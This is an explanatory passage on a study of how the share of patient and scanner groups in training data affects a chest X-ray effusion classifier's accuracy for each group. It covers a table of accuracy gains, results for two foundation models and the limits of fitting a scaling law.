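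To test the prediction, Alloula and colleagues trained an effusion classifier on a random part of MIMIC-CXR. They then trained it further on sets of equal size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The table shows how much a group's accuracy rose across that range, estimated from a straight-line fit and averaged over the two groups. Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the share of diseased patients labelled correctly and the share of healthy patients labelled correctly.

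| Groups | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Side and frontal views | 3.4 |
| Portable and fixed scanners | 2.6 |
| Patients lying down and upright | 1.3 |
| With and without support devices | 1.0 |
| Under and over 60 | 0.9 |
| Women and men | 0.4 |
| White and non-White patients | −0.3 |
| Random halves | 0.0 |

Groups that were further apart were generally more sensitive to their shares of the data. The same pattern appeared in skin-lesion photos and online comments. When the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, the strength of the correlation between distance and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Each dataset had only five to ten ways of dividing the examples into groups, so these figures are imprecise.

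Three simpler predictors were less consistent than distance: a group's share of the original training data, the network's initial accuracy on the group, and how unequal the group's label counts were. For online comments, however, initial accuracy and unequal label counts were also good predictors, with correlations with sensitivity stronger than 0.9.

The prediction also held for two chest X-ray foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing the training images by view or scanner type raised the groups' accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The test on these models is the most useful one for developers, because they can measure the distances before collecting data to adapt such a model.

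The evidence that distance causes the sensitivity is weaker. When the researchers penalised a network for separating groups, the distance fell by about 13% and the sensitivity disappeared. But overall accuracy also fell from 79% to 74%, so the network may have lost information that made extra images of a group useful.

The small effect of sex is compatible with the finding that networks can predict sex from chest X-rays almost perfectly, because a network trained to find effusions does not have to separate women from men in its representation. It is also compatible with the experiments of Larrazabal and colleagues, in which classifiers did worse on a sex that was missing from their training data, because Alloula and colleagues trained every classifier on both sexes before changing the shares. Group shares affected the network's loss about ten times as strongly in training from scratch as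 in retraining only the last layer. A small effect in an already trained network therefore does not show that developers can safely leave a group out from the start.

Alloula and colleagues tried to fit the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues to MIMIC-CXR, but the constants changed greatly with small changes in the data. For one sex, the estimate of the constant τ was about 3,100, with a standard deviation of about 13,700. They fitted straight lines instead, which were more stable but show only how strongly a group's share matters, not which share is best. They warn that a precise target, such as 35% women and 65% men, would probably be unreliable.
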